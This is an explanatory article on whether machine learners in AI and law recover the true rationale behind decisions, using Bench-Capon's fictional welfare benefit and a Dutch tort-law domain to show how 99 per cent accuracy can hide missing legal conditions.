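# Do rule learners recover the true reasons behind legal and moral decisions?

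## What it means to decide for the right reasons

Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built programs that learn to decide new cases from the facts and outcomes of past ones. Researchers usually judge such a program by its accuracy, the share of new cases it decides correctly. But a program can be highly accurate while using a rule quite different from the one the judges or officials applied. To find out when this happens, some researchers use invented or simplified areas of law, where they know the rule and can compare it with what the program learned.

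Take a library that sometimes waives the fine on an overdue book. A program has to learn when, from four past decisions:

| Borrower | Age | Days late | Fine waived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 2 | yes |
| Ben | 15 | 3 | yes |
| Carla | 34 | 20 | no |
| Dev | 51 | 16 | no |

One rule waives the fine for anyone under 18, and another waives it for anyone less than a week late. Both fit all four cases in the table. But if Eva, aged 16, returns a book 30 days late, she pays nothing under the age rule and pays the fine under the lateness rule. The table gives no reason to choose one rule over the other, and more cases of punctual children and late adults would not help. Even a program that knew that age was the deciding fact could not determine the cut-off, because any age from 16 to 34 fits the table.

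Suppose the librarian decided by age, with 18 as the limit. This is the ground-truth rule, meaning the rule that generated the decisions. The experimenter knows this rule, but the learner does not see it. Each requirement in the rule is a condition. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) defines a rationale as "the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied". Rationale recovery is the extent to which a learned model contains the conditions that generated the decisions, as distinct from how often it matches those decisions. A program that learned the lateness rule has perfect accuracy on the table but contains none of these conditions.

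Larger datasets have the same problem. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different equations often fit one dataset with about the same error, and he called this the Rashomon effect (*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). The effect is common where outcomes are noisy, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the prediction of reoffending as an example.

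### How programs learn from cases

A statistical learner fits numerical weights to examples without producing an explicit rule. The most important kind here is the neural network, which Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, describes as layers of connected nodes, with an input layer for the facts, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer for the answer. The library would need two input nodes, for age and days late, and one output node, where 1 means "waive" and 0 means "charge". Every link between nodes has a weight, and every node has a bias, a number that shifts its output up or down. These weights and biases start at arbitrary values. The program feeds in Ana's age and lateness and computes an output of, say, 0.4. The right answer is 1, so it adjusts the weights and biases slightly to move the output closer to 1. It does the same for the other borrowers, then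 repeats the whole process, often thousands of times, until its outputs are close enough to the known answers. The result is a list of numbers that may amount to the age rule, the lateness rule or some blend of the two, and it is hard to tell which by looking at them.

A rule learner (also called a symbolic learner) outputs explicit if-then rules. One common procedure starts with a rule that is far too general, "waive every fine", and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers anyone who had to pay. Adding "if the borrower is under 18" excludes Carla and Dev, so the search stops. Adding "if the book is less than a week late" would also have ended the search. Other programs start with a rule so specific that it describes a single case, then make it more general.

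Inductive logic programming, a branch of rule learning, adds background knowledge to the examples. The program receives cases in which the conclusion holds, cases in which it does not, and a stock of other facts and rules. It then searches for new rules which, together with that stock, imply as many of the positive cases and as few of the negative ones as possible. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate this with four people. Alice is happy; Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The background facts are that Alice and Bob build Lego for a living, that Claire and Dave are estate agents, and that Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. From this a program can induce

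`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

which reads: A is happy if A is a Lego builder and A enjoys Lego. The rule is perfectly legible, but legibility does not make it the right one. "A is happy if A enjoys Lego and is not an estate agent" fits the same four people, and the two rules part company over a teacher who enjoys Lego.

In practice, designers decide between rival rules by restricting which facts may appear in a rule or how long it may be. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) apply rule learning to Italian criminal law. They wrote articles of the criminal code by hand as background knowledge, including one under which a theft counts as snatching if the thief used force on the object but not on the person. Their program then learns further rules from earlier verdicts, and the general aim is to find a minimal set that explains the examples. Preferring short rules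 is sensible, but the rules legislators write are not always short.

### Three standards of recovery

The weakest requirement for a learned model is that its answers match the actual outcomes on cases like the training cases. An ordinary test set can establish this, within sampling error. The experimenter draws new cases in the same way as the training cases, withholds their outcomes from the model, and counts how many of its answers match. The lateness rule passes this test as long as the library's borrowers remain like those in the training cases.

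A stricter standard requires the model to give the same answers as the ground-truth rule on every possible combination of the recorded facts, including rare ones. When there are few facts, experimenters can test every combination. Steging and colleagues encoded the Dutch law on compensation for wrongful acts with ten yes-or-no facts and tested their networks on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical, since Bench-Capon's fictional welfare benefit, as Steging and colleagues later formalised it, allows about 52 billion combinations of its twelve relevant facts. If the model consists of explicit rules, a logical proof that the learned rule and the ground-truth rule are equivalent can replace the enumeration. For all but small networks, experimenters usually have to rely on dedicated test sets, which keep every condition but one satisfied so that the answer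 depends on that one alone. Wrong answers on such a set prove that the model departs from the rule, while right answers make agreement on every case more likely but don't prove it.

The most demanding standard is that the learned rule states the same conditions as the ground-truth rule, in the same form. Consider a benefit that requires contributions in at least four of the last five years. A rule learner that cannot count might express this as five separate rules, one for each way of choosing four years out of five. These rules would give the right answer in every possible case, but an official could not easily recognise the requirement in them. If parliament lowered the threshold to three, the program would need ten new rules to match a change of one number in the original. No number of test cases can show that two rules have the same form, so somebody has to read the model and compare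 it with the ground-truth rule. The standard therefore applies directly only to rule learners, or to rules that a researcher has managed to extract from a network.

### Why the reasons matter

A speech recognition system only needs to transcribe correctly, but in law, "It is not enough to perform well, the performance must also be justified," as Bench-Capon wrote. A person who loses a case is entitled to know which requirement they failed, and needs to know it to appeal. A program that gives the right answer may still be unable to provide this explanation. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset for predicting which statutes apply in Indian cases, includes an example in which a model named the correct provision, section 147 of the Indian Penal Code, but its reasoning diverged from the passage that legal experts had marked.

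A wrong rule also concentrates its errors on one kind of case. If the library's program has learned the lateness rule, it will keep charging every child whose book is more than a week overdue. In the Dutch experiment by Steging and colleagues, networks that scored about 98 per cent on ordinary test cases still imposed liability in most of the cases where the act was not imputable to the person. When several models are equally accurate, the choice among them can determine whom the errors affect. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which disagreement between such models disproportionately affected minority groups. It also adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe the position of someone refused a loan by one model when another, equally accurate, would have approved it.

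A rule that fits past decisions can also fail when the cases change. Suppose the library starts sending reminders, and 40 per cent of its fines now go to adults who are a day or two late. The lateness rule, which had made no errors before, gets all of those cases wrong. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the same problem in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, where models with equally strong test results behaved very differently once in use. The accuracy of Bench-Capon's networks fell from about 99 per cent to between 72 and 77 per cent when he changed only the mix of refused claims.

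*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. A model that only imitates the surface of moral reasoning could perform well without being competent. The philosopher Joshua May and co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue, in a paper that his university, UAB, has summarised, that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will go on behaving well at scale. This is essentially the library argument, that a record of good answers covers only the situations somebody thought to test.

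### The case for judging by results

Not everyone accepts that the reasons matter so much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it still helped patients. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies this argument to law with the maxim "Consider the Output, Not the Method". He proposes a contest between a program and, say, ten average human performers, in which a panel of experts grades the work blind. If the program does at least as well as the average human, he considers it good enough to use, however it arrives at its answers. He thinks programs should be compared with human judges, who are far from perfect.

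Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given 61 US federal judges, which was to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a claim arising from a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Posner and Saran caution that some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The case came in eight versions, which varied the place of the accident, the court's rule for choosing between the two laws, and which party deserved sympathy. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident, or always favoured the sympathetic party, would have been right in only four of the eight. The perfect score is therefore evidence that GPT-5 wasn't following one of several wrong rules, and it reveals more about the model's reasons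 than the same accuracy on less varied cases would. But GPT-5 was given the statutes, precedents and briefs, whereas a program that learns from decided cases has to find the rule for itself.

The comparison with medicine is also weak in one respect, because later outcomes can't show that refusing a benefit claim was a mistake. The right decision is whatever the rule gives when someone applies it properly. Patients' outcomes, by contrast, show whether a drug works, whatever theory anyone holds about it.

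Much therefore depends on which cases the program gets right. If it agreed with the rule on every possible case, it would make no errors that could fall mainly on one group, and a change in the mix of cases would not make it less accurate. The only remaining demand would be that it justify its decisions. Volokh largely accepts this demand, since he thinks AI judges would have to write explanatory opinions to be credible. But he judges an opinion by whether it persuades, and a program could write a persuasive opinion for a decision it had reached on other grounds. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, similarly argues that even a system that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would be relying on correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

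### Open texture and the turn to invented law

Legal rules are seldom as crisp as "under 18". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how a legal concept has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt" (quoted in *Metis AI*, 2026). His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, imagines a visitor on a scooter who concludes that the ban covers only vehicles dangerous to passers-by, rides in, and is fined. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further and held that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

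Legislators often leave terms such as "reasonable" or "fair" open on purpose to give courts discretion, according to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025). Further definitions do not remove the vagueness, since each uses words that also need defining. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) presents Hart's view that precedents resolve much of it, with each decided case showing how the rule applies to similar cases.

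If past cases carry the meaning, a program trained on them might learn it without anyone having to write it down. This possibility attracted Bench-Capon to neural networks. Earlier legal software had left users to resolve the open terms or had relied on laborious analysis by experts, whereas a network needed only classified examples. He wanted to know whether it would also arrive at an acceptable rationale. He could not use real cases to test this, because if nobody fully understands an area of law, nobody can say what a program has missed. Rationales are still difficult to assess. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of human rights judgments, notes how little guidance exists on evaluating them.

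Bench-Capon therefore invented a welfare benefit with six conditions and had a program generate the claims. He then knew the exact rule behind the decisions, which no real body of case law provides, and could check a network's treatment of each condition against it. The drawback, which he acknowledged, is that a rule with exact conditions is not open-textured and only appears so to a learner that is not given the rule. He reported that blurring the sharp distinctions gave broadly the same results, but a blurred threshold is still quite different from a dispute over what "reasonable" means.

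## Building a legal domain whose rules are known

Bench-Capon's fictional benefit helps pensioners pay for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet all six conditions in the table. The last column gives the share of people who would meet each condition if every fact about them were random. Age and distance range from 0 to 100 and capital from £0 to £10,000, the ranges Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023) chose when they rebuilt the domain in *Arguments, rules and cases in law*.

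| | Requirement | Type of condition | Random people who meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man) | Threshold that depends on another fact | 38% |
| C2 | Paid contributions in at least four of the last five years | m-of-n | 19% |
| C3 | Is the patient's spouse | Boolean, must be true | 50% |
| C4 | Is not absent from the UK | Boolean, must be false | 50% |
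| C5 | Has capital of no more than £3,000 | Threshold | 30% |
| C6 | For an in-patient's spouse, lives less than 50 miles from the hospital; for an out-patient's spouse, at least 50 miles away | Threshold that reverses | 50% |

A Boolean condition depends on one yes-or-no fact, and a threshold condition compares a number with a limit. An m-of-n condition requires at least m of n facts to be true, in this case four out of five. Under the distance condition, living 20 miles away qualifies a claimant whose spouse is an in-patient but disqualifies a claimant whose spouse is an out-patient.

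In logical notation, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇔ means "exactly when", the rule is:

```
Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6
C1 ⇔ (female ∧ age ≥ 60) ∨ (male ∧ age ≥ 65)
C2 ⇔ con1 + con2 + con3 + con4 + con5 ≥ 4
C3 ⇔ spouse
C4 ⇔ ¬absent
C5 ⇔ ¬(capital ≥ 3000)
C6 ⇔ (in-patient ∧ distance < 50) ∨ (out-patient ∧ distance ≥ 50)
```

These conditions resemble the ones that officials apply in practice. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) read each as a checkable version of a vaguer idea. The age limits stand for "elderly", and the spouse condition for "close relative". They concede that the distance condition may seem contrived. They worry more about the contributions condition, because law often requires officials to consider several factors, none of them necessary or sufficient. Their example is deciding whether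 a couple who live together should count as married for benefit purposes.

The six conditions draw on twelve facts: age, sex, five contribution years, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise attributes, facts with no bearing on the decision, so each claim has 64 values and an outcome. Someone who doesn't understand an area of law can't tell which facts matter, so the easiest policy is to record them all. He tested whether the irrelevant facts would harm the networks and found that they made little difference.

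Papers that use the benefit don't always use the same numbers. In his list of conditions, Bench-Capon mentions only "a certain distance", and he gives the figure of 50 miles later, when he discusses the results. As Rijsbosch (2021) points out in *Responsible AI*, he also didn't specify the range of each fact, so anyone who rebuilds the domain has to choose the ranges. Možina and colleagues describe their data as the 1993 data, yet their ideal rules put the distance limit at 750, and one of their claimants lives at a distance of 1,320. A learned limit of 735 is therefore nearly right in their experiment, although it is far outside the range that Steging and colleagues use.

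The capital limit is 3,000 in all these versions, but Možina and colleagues also print a rule with a limit of 300, taken from an earlier experiment by Johnston and Governatori. The 300 may be a misprint. The wording of the condition also differs from the formula, since a claimant with exactly £3,000 qualifies under the wording but fails under the formula.

### Generating the claims

If a program drew all twelve facts at random, only 0.27 per cent of claimants would qualify, which is the product of the shares in the table. A learner could then be right more than 99 per cent of the time by refusing everybody. Experimenters therefore make half of the claimants eligible by drawing their facts at random from the values that satisfy the conditions.

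The program can make the other half of the claimants fail in two ways. For type A data, it divides the ineligible claimants into six equal groups and makes each group fail a different condition. It draws their other facts at random, so most also fail other conditions by chance. For type B data, it forms the same six groups but makes each claimant satisfy the other five conditions. Bench-Capon's training sets of both types each contained 2,400 claims, with 1,200 eligible claimants and 200 ineligible claimants in each of the six groups.

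| | Eligible | Ineligible, type A | Ineligible, type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 84, female | 41, male | 84, female |
| Years of contributions | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Patient's spouse | yes | no | yes |
| Absent from the UK | no | no | no |
| Capital | £1,569 | £6,200 | £1,569 |
| Patient type and distance | out-patient, 74 miles | in-patient, 22 miles | out-patient, 30 miles |
| Conditions failed | none | age, contributions, spouse, capital | distance |

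The eligible woman is an example from Steging, Renooij and Verheij's *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, and the two ineligible claimants are illustrations. The man belongs to the group that had to fail the spouse condition, and his other three failures are accidental. Steging and colleagues report that ineligible claimants in type A data fail 4.1 conditions on average, so his four failures are typical. The type B claimant differs from the eligible woman only in living 44 miles closer to the hospital.

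A type A dataset can also contain people who fail only one condition. Možina and colleagues list an 84-year-old man who had paid contributions in three years out of five and met every other condition. But with the ranges above, only about nine of the 1,200 ineligible claimants in a type A training set would fail a single condition, and about one would fail only the distance condition. Možina and colleagues describe a slightly different procedure, which decides at random whether each remaining condition holds. If the odds are even, about 37 claimants would fail a single condition, six of them the distance condition.

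### What makes a condition hard to learn

Steging and colleagues expect the two Boolean conditions to be the easiest, followed by capital, contributions and age, and then distance. The Boolean conditions should be easy because one fact is enough to refuse a claim.

The learner also has to find the capital limit, and how precisely it can do so depends on the range of amounts. In a type B training set, the 200 people with too much capital have amounts spread across a £7,000 range, or about one person for every £35. A learner could easily place the limit tens of pounds away from £3,000 without contradicting any of the cases.

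The difficulty of the contributions condition depends on the learner. A neural network adds up weighted inputs, so it can represent "at least four of these five" almost directly. A rule learner that can't count needs ten rules to describe who fails, one for each pair of missed years, and evidence for each rule. There are 26 ways to miss two or more years out of five, so the 200 people who fail this condition in a type B training set include only about eight who missed any particular pair of years and no others.

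Sex affects the outcome only between the ages of 60 and 64. A learner that sets the limit at 60 for everyone misclassifies only men in that age band, and in type A data almost all of those men fail another condition anyway. In the data that Možina and colleagues used, all of them did, so a learner could classify every claim correctly without using sex. They conclude that the learning systems were not really at fault for missing it. A type B training set of 2,400 would contain about eight men who fail only because of the higher limit. These cases contradict a single limit of 60, but a learner that ignored them would lose only a third of a percentage point of accuracy.

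The distance condition is a variation of "exclusive or" (XOR), a function that is true when exactly one of two facts is true. Half of in-patients' spouses meet it, and so do half of out-patients' spouses. Across both kinds of patient, people who live near the hospital meet it as often as people who live far away. Each fact is therefore useful only when the learner combines it with the other. This is a particular problem for rule learners that add one requirement at a time, because neither "in-patient" nor "less than 50 miles" improves the rule by itself.

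Steging and colleagues put the distance limit at 50 miles, in the middle of the range, which made the condition as hard as possible to detect from single facts. If the limit were 10 miles, about 90 per cent of out-patients' spouses would meet the condition but only about 10 per cent of in-patients' spouses would, so patient type alone would be a good guide to whether it was met.

### Dutch tort law

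The welfare conditions are independent of one another and have no exceptions. To test a rule with both complications, Steging and colleagues turned to a real one, articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, which determine when someone must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. They reduced a case to ten yes-or-no facts. With the authors' abbreviations spelled out, the rule is:

```
duty ⇔ c1 ∧ c2 ∧ c3 ∧ c4 ∧ c5
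c1 ⇔ causation
c2 ⇔ fault ∨ law ∨ opinion
c3 ⇔ unwritten ∨ (statute ∧ ¬justified) ∨ (right ∧ ¬justified)
c4 ⇔ damage
c5 ⇔ ¬(statute ∧ ¬purpose)
```

There must be damage, and the act must have caused it. Under c2, the act must be imputable to the person, either because they were at fault or because the law or common opinion makes them answerable for its cause. Under c3, the act must be unlawful, meaning that it violated an unwritten rule of proper social conduct, a statutory duty or someone's right. A ground of justification excuses the violation of a statutory duty or a right. For example, someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire violates a right but may have a justification. Under c5, a person who violated a statutory duty escapes liability if that duty was not meant to prevent this kind of damage.

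The statutory duty appears in both c3, where violating it can make an act unlawful, and c5, where violating it can remove the duty to repair. Suppose someone violates a right without justification, and the "purpose" fact is false. Under the formula, they have to pay if they broke no statute, but owe nothing if they also broke one. As with distance in the welfare benefit, a learner can't give the statutory violation a fixed positive or negative influence.

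Of the 1,024 possible cases, those with a duty to repair are few enough to count by hand. Causation and damage must both be true, so each has only one allowed value. c2 requires at least one of the three grounds of imputability, so seven of their eight combinations satisfy it.

The other five facts have to satisfy both c3 and c5. If the person violated no statutory duty, c5 holds automatically and the purpose fact can be true or false. The act is then unlawful if it violates an unwritten rule (four combinations of right and justification) or if it violates no unwritten rule but violates a right without justification (one combination). This gives 5 × 2 = 10 combinations. If the person did violate a statutory duty, the purpose fact must be true. The act is then unlawful if it also violates an unwritten rule (four combinations) or if it violates no unwritten rule but has no justification (two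 combinations, since it doesn't matter whether the act violates a right). This adds 6, for a total of 16. A duty to repair therefore exists in 7 × 16 = 112 cases, or 11 per cent, and not in the other 912.

The same arithmetic exposes a slip in the published descriptions. Steging and colleagues call c2 unlawfulness and c3 imputability in both of their 2021 papers, the longer study and the conference version by Steging and colleagues, and the labels are the same in the 2023 description. Yet the facts in c2 are the ones that the Civil Code lists as grounds for imputing an act. The sizes of the dedicated test sets show what happened:

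- If c2 is the condition under test, its three facts can take all 8 combinations, while the other facts satisfy the remaining conditions in 16 ways. This gives 8 × 16 = 128 cases, and 112 of them (87.5 per cent) carry a duty. These are the published figures for the imputability test set.
- If c3 is the condition under test, there are 7 ways to satisfy c2, 8 combinations of unwritten rule, right and justification, and 3 combinations of statute and purpose that satisfy c5. This gives 7 × 8 × 3 = 168 cases, of which 112 (66.7 per cent) carry a duty. These are the published figures for the unlawfulness test set.

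The authors therefore named the test sets correctly and swapped the labels only in the text. Steging's (2022) slides for a later talk, *Responsible AI*, list c2 as imputability, with the split of 87.5 to 12.5. The finding that networks largely ignored imputability still stands, and it concerns c2.

These counts also help to explain why imputability was hard to learn. It is the only missing condition in 16 of the 912 cases without a duty, whereas unlawfulness is the only one missing in 56. The smaller training sets contained 500 cases, half of them with a duty, and covered 362 of all possible cases (35.35 per cent). This is exactly the number covered by a set with all 112 cases with a duty and 250 different cases without one. If the sets were built this way, a network was trained on every case with a duty, but on only about four of the 16 in which imputability alone was missing.

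The law is real, but the ground-truth rule is the researchers' version of it. In the translation that Steging and colleagues print, the exception for justified acts seems to cover all three kinds of unlawful act, but in their formula it doesn't cover breaches of unwritten rules. If it covered all three, 70 cases would carry a duty instead of 112. The difference doesn't affect the experiments, which compare a network with the formula, but a network that recovered the formula perfectly could still be wrong about Dutch law.

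### The objection to artificial data

Možina and colleagues accept that artificial data may not represent real applications. They defend its use by arguing that researchers normally test a new learning method on such data first, because they can control the experiment better and assess more easily what the method has learned.

How realistic the cases need to be depends on the claim. One counterexample from a fictional benefit is enough to refute the idea that an accurate program must have learned the rule. Estimating how often accurate programs rely on the wrong reasons in real benefit offices requires cases that resemble real claims, and these clearly don't. For example, ages start at zero, so the people who fail only the age condition include small children with four years of contributions and a spouse in hospital.

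Researchers also disagree about which type of data is more realistic. In their work on explainable AI, Steging and colleagues choose type A because the experimenter controls so little of it. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals would tend to involve near misses and failing only one or two conditions, which is closer to type B. He did not consider this conclusive, since it assumes that claimants roughly understand the rules. His argument is still the better one, because leaving facts to chance doesn't make them resemble those of real claimants. But type B data also contain few near misses. Of the 200 people in a training set who fail on age, only about 16 are within five years of the limit.

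Some researchers have made the data less tidy. Bench-Capon ran experiments with blurred boundaries. He gave no figures for them, but the results hardly changed, so the sharp limits alone probably did not cause his networks to miss conditions.

Real decisions also contain errors. Možina and colleagues cite a UK parliamentary report that put the error rate for one disability benefit at 50 per cent. To imitate such errors, they replaced some outcomes in the training data with random ones. Replacing 20 per cent made about one outcome in ten wrong and lowered the accuracy of CN2, a standard rule learner, from 99.5 to 88.7 per cent on error-free test cases.

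In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij started from a model that legal experts had built of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The model has 32 yes-or-no factors grouped into five issues. They generated cases from it, then reduced the number of cases, reversed some of the facts or deleted some. Even with 5,000 unaltered cases, networks learned the simple issues better than the complex ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the networks scored 100 on an issue that depends on a single factor, and 93 and 95 on the two most complex issues. Reversing more facts made the networks' decisions and reasons worse. Rijsbosch built another domain from the conditions for a Dutch childcare benefit, and his networks again reached high accuracy without learning all the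 conditions. So the problem is not limited to Bench-Capon's six conditions, although all of these cases are artificial.

Steging and colleagues published their generating code in 2023 along with three datasets, so other researchers can repeat or vary the experiments. One dataset contains 2,000 type A welfare claims, another 2,000 type B claims, and the third all 1,024 tort cases. Users of the code can change the number of cases, the number of noise attributes and the share of eligible claimants. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) uses the type A dataset to compare the accuracy of several methods, but leaves a thorough evaluation of their rationales out of scope.

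If the learner is a large language model, it may have seen published test cases and their answers during training. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, therefore recommend generating new test cases from a formal structure that fixes the right answer. They did this with puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying, using 474 names and 90 statements to vary the wording. Nobody can generate a new set of real judgments with answers that are certain to be right.

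## Why 99 per cent accuracy can hide a missing condition

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, on 2,400 type A claims. He then tested them on 2,000 new claims generated by the same program with a different random seed. The networks decided about 99 per cent of these correctly, which he thought "might be considered acceptable, even in a legal application". But on single-failure claims, as in type B data, they scored only 72 to 77 per cent.

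Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021. The 1993 paper leaves out settings such as the learning rate, so they used a standard modern library and chose the settings themselves. They averaged the results of 50 runs, each with newly generated data and newly trained networks. They also trained networks on 50,000 claims, because the 2,400 used in 1993 is small by current standards and the original networks might have needed more examples.

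The table gives the accuracy of the networks trained on type A data. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage correct on type A test claims and the second is the percentage on type B test claims.

| Hidden layers | 1993, 2,400 training claims | 2021, 2,400 training claims | 2021, 50,000 training claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.25 / 72.25 | 98.97 / 72.39 | 99.80 / 80.98 |
| Two | 98.90 / 76.67 | 98.87 / 72.56 | 99.79 / 83.49 |
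| Three | 98.75 / 74.33 | 98.92 / 70.97 | 99.78 / 82.89 |

With 2,400 training claims, the new networks did about as well as the old ones. With 50,000, their error rate on type A claims fell from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but they still got more than 16 per cent of type B claims wrong.

Half of the people in the 2021 test sets are eligible. If a network approved every eligible person, a score of 72 per cent on type B claims would mean that it wrongly approved more than half of the ineligible people. On type A claims, the same network would wrongly approve only about one ineligible person in fifty.

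### Bench-Capon's arithmetic

When Bench-Capon varied age and distance separately, he found that his networks mostly treated both conditions as satisfied. He explained that they could still score 99 per cent because a type A claimant who fails one condition will probably fail another as well, so a network can correctly refuse a claim for the wrong reason.

He worked this out for a set of 2,400 people that included six groups of 200 ineligible people. Everyone in a group failed that group's condition, and he assumed they had an even chance of failing each of the others. Suppose a network has learned only the spouse condition and treats the other five as always met. It correctly refuses all 200 people in the spouse group. Half of the other 1,000 ineligible people are also not the patient's spouse, so it refuses another 500. It therefore refuses 700 of the 1,200 ineligible people after learning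 one condition out of six.

| Conditions learned | Caught in their own groups | Caught by chance | Total caught | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 600 | 525 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 800 | 375 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

The last column also includes the 1,200 eligible people, whom such a network always approves. With four conditions, it makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 claims, very close to what the real networks achieved.

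Bench-Capon conceded that this "proves little", since it depends on how the failures are distributed. Even odds are wrong for some conditions. A random person has a 50 per cent chance of being the patient's spouse but only a 19 per cent chance of having paid enough contributions. With even odds, ineligible people would fail 3.5 conditions on average. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues published, the average is about 4.0, much closer to the 4.1 that they report.

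### The same calculation with the real odds

A more exact figure, which neither paper gives, follows from those ranges. Take a rule that applies the contributions, spouse, absence and capital conditions perfectly but leaves out age and distance. It approves every eligible person and refuses all 800 people in the groups for its own four conditions. It can go wrong only with the 400 people in the age and distance groups, and only when they happen to meet all four of the conditions it does apply. The probability of that is

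6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 per cent. The rule therefore approves five or six of the 400 by mistake and scores 99.77 per cent on type A data. In type B data all 400 meet the other conditions, so it approves every one of them and scores 83.3 per cent.

The same method gives the expected scores of other incomplete rules:

| Rule | Type A accuracy | Type B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All six conditions | 100% | 100% |
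| All except distance | 99.96% | 91.7% |
| All except age and distance | 99.77% | 83.3% |
| Only contributions, capital and absence | 99.3% | 75.0% |
| Only contributions and capital | 98.1% | 66.7% |
| Only contributions | 92.2% | 58.3% |

Two of the six conditions are enough for 98 per cent accuracy, provided they are the two that random people most often fail. A rule that leaves out any one condition still scores at least 99.88 per cent, and a rule that leaves out any two scores at least 99.2 per cent. Bench-Capon's most accurate network scored 99.25 per cent. A score at that level can't show that a network has learned any particular condition, because a rule without that condition could score just as high.

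This limits what researchers can learn by comparing methods' accuracy on the published type A file, as *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* does. Of the file's 2,000 claims, a method that recovered the whole rule would classify about five more correctly than one that left out age and distance.

### Counting the missing conditions

The networks trained on 50,000 claims scored 99.8 per cent on type A data and 81 to 83.5 per cent on type B. A rule that applied the other four conditions but left out age and distance would score almost exactly the same. However, the networks must have learned something about both age and distance, because on the tests aimed at those conditions alone they did better than they could have done by ignoring them, though still badly. Some of their errors on type B claims must therefore have come from the other four conditions.

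The networks trained on 2,400 claims were further from the rule. In a type B test set where half the people are eligible, each condition accounts for a sixth of the ineligible half, or one twelfth of all claims, so ignoring one condition completely lowers accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. The 2021 networks lost between 27 and 29 points, equivalent to ignoring more than three conditions. Bench-Capon's explanation, that a network learns four conditions perfectly and guesses the other two, would overstate how much of the rule these networks learned.

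This is harder to say of his own networks, because he doesn't state how many people in his single-failure test set were eligible. If half were, each ignored condition would take away a twelfth of the score, and his networks missed the equivalent of about three conditions. If none were, each ignored condition would take away a sixth, and the networks missed the equivalent of only about one and a half.

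Even with a known test set, lost accuracy can't be converted directly into a number of missing conditions. A lenient rule could check all six conditions exactly but refuse only people who fail at least two. In type A data, only about nine people in 2,400 fail exactly one condition, so the rule would score 99.6 per cent. In type B data, every ineligible person fails exactly one, so it would score 50 per cent. The one-twelfth calculation would then give six missing conditions, even though the rule checks all six.

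Neural networks could easily learn something like this lenient rule. A typical ineligible person in type A data fails four conditions, so their weighted total can fall far below the approval threshold even if no single failure would be enough to bring it below.

Rijsbosch's replication supports this account better than the idea that the networks learned four conditions and guessed the other two. His networks, averaged over 100 runs, scored more than 98 per cent on type A claims and between 74 and 75 per cent on type B, a loss equivalent to missing about three conditions. But when he tested all six separately, he found that the networks had almost completely ignored only one, distance. They had learned the other five only in part, even the two yes-or-no conditions. He suggests that the networks may have found a different pattern in the data, possibly a more difficult one. *The XAI Paradox*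 (2019), by Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, had reached a similar conclusion from other artificial datasets. When several conditions defined the data, the systems learned "a completely different confounding structure" that still gave accurate answers.

### Are the conditions too hard, or just unnecessary?

Age and distance are also the two conditions in which the effect of one fact depends on another. Perhaps the networks missed them because they were too hard to learn, and the overlap between failures explains only why the accuracy stayed high.

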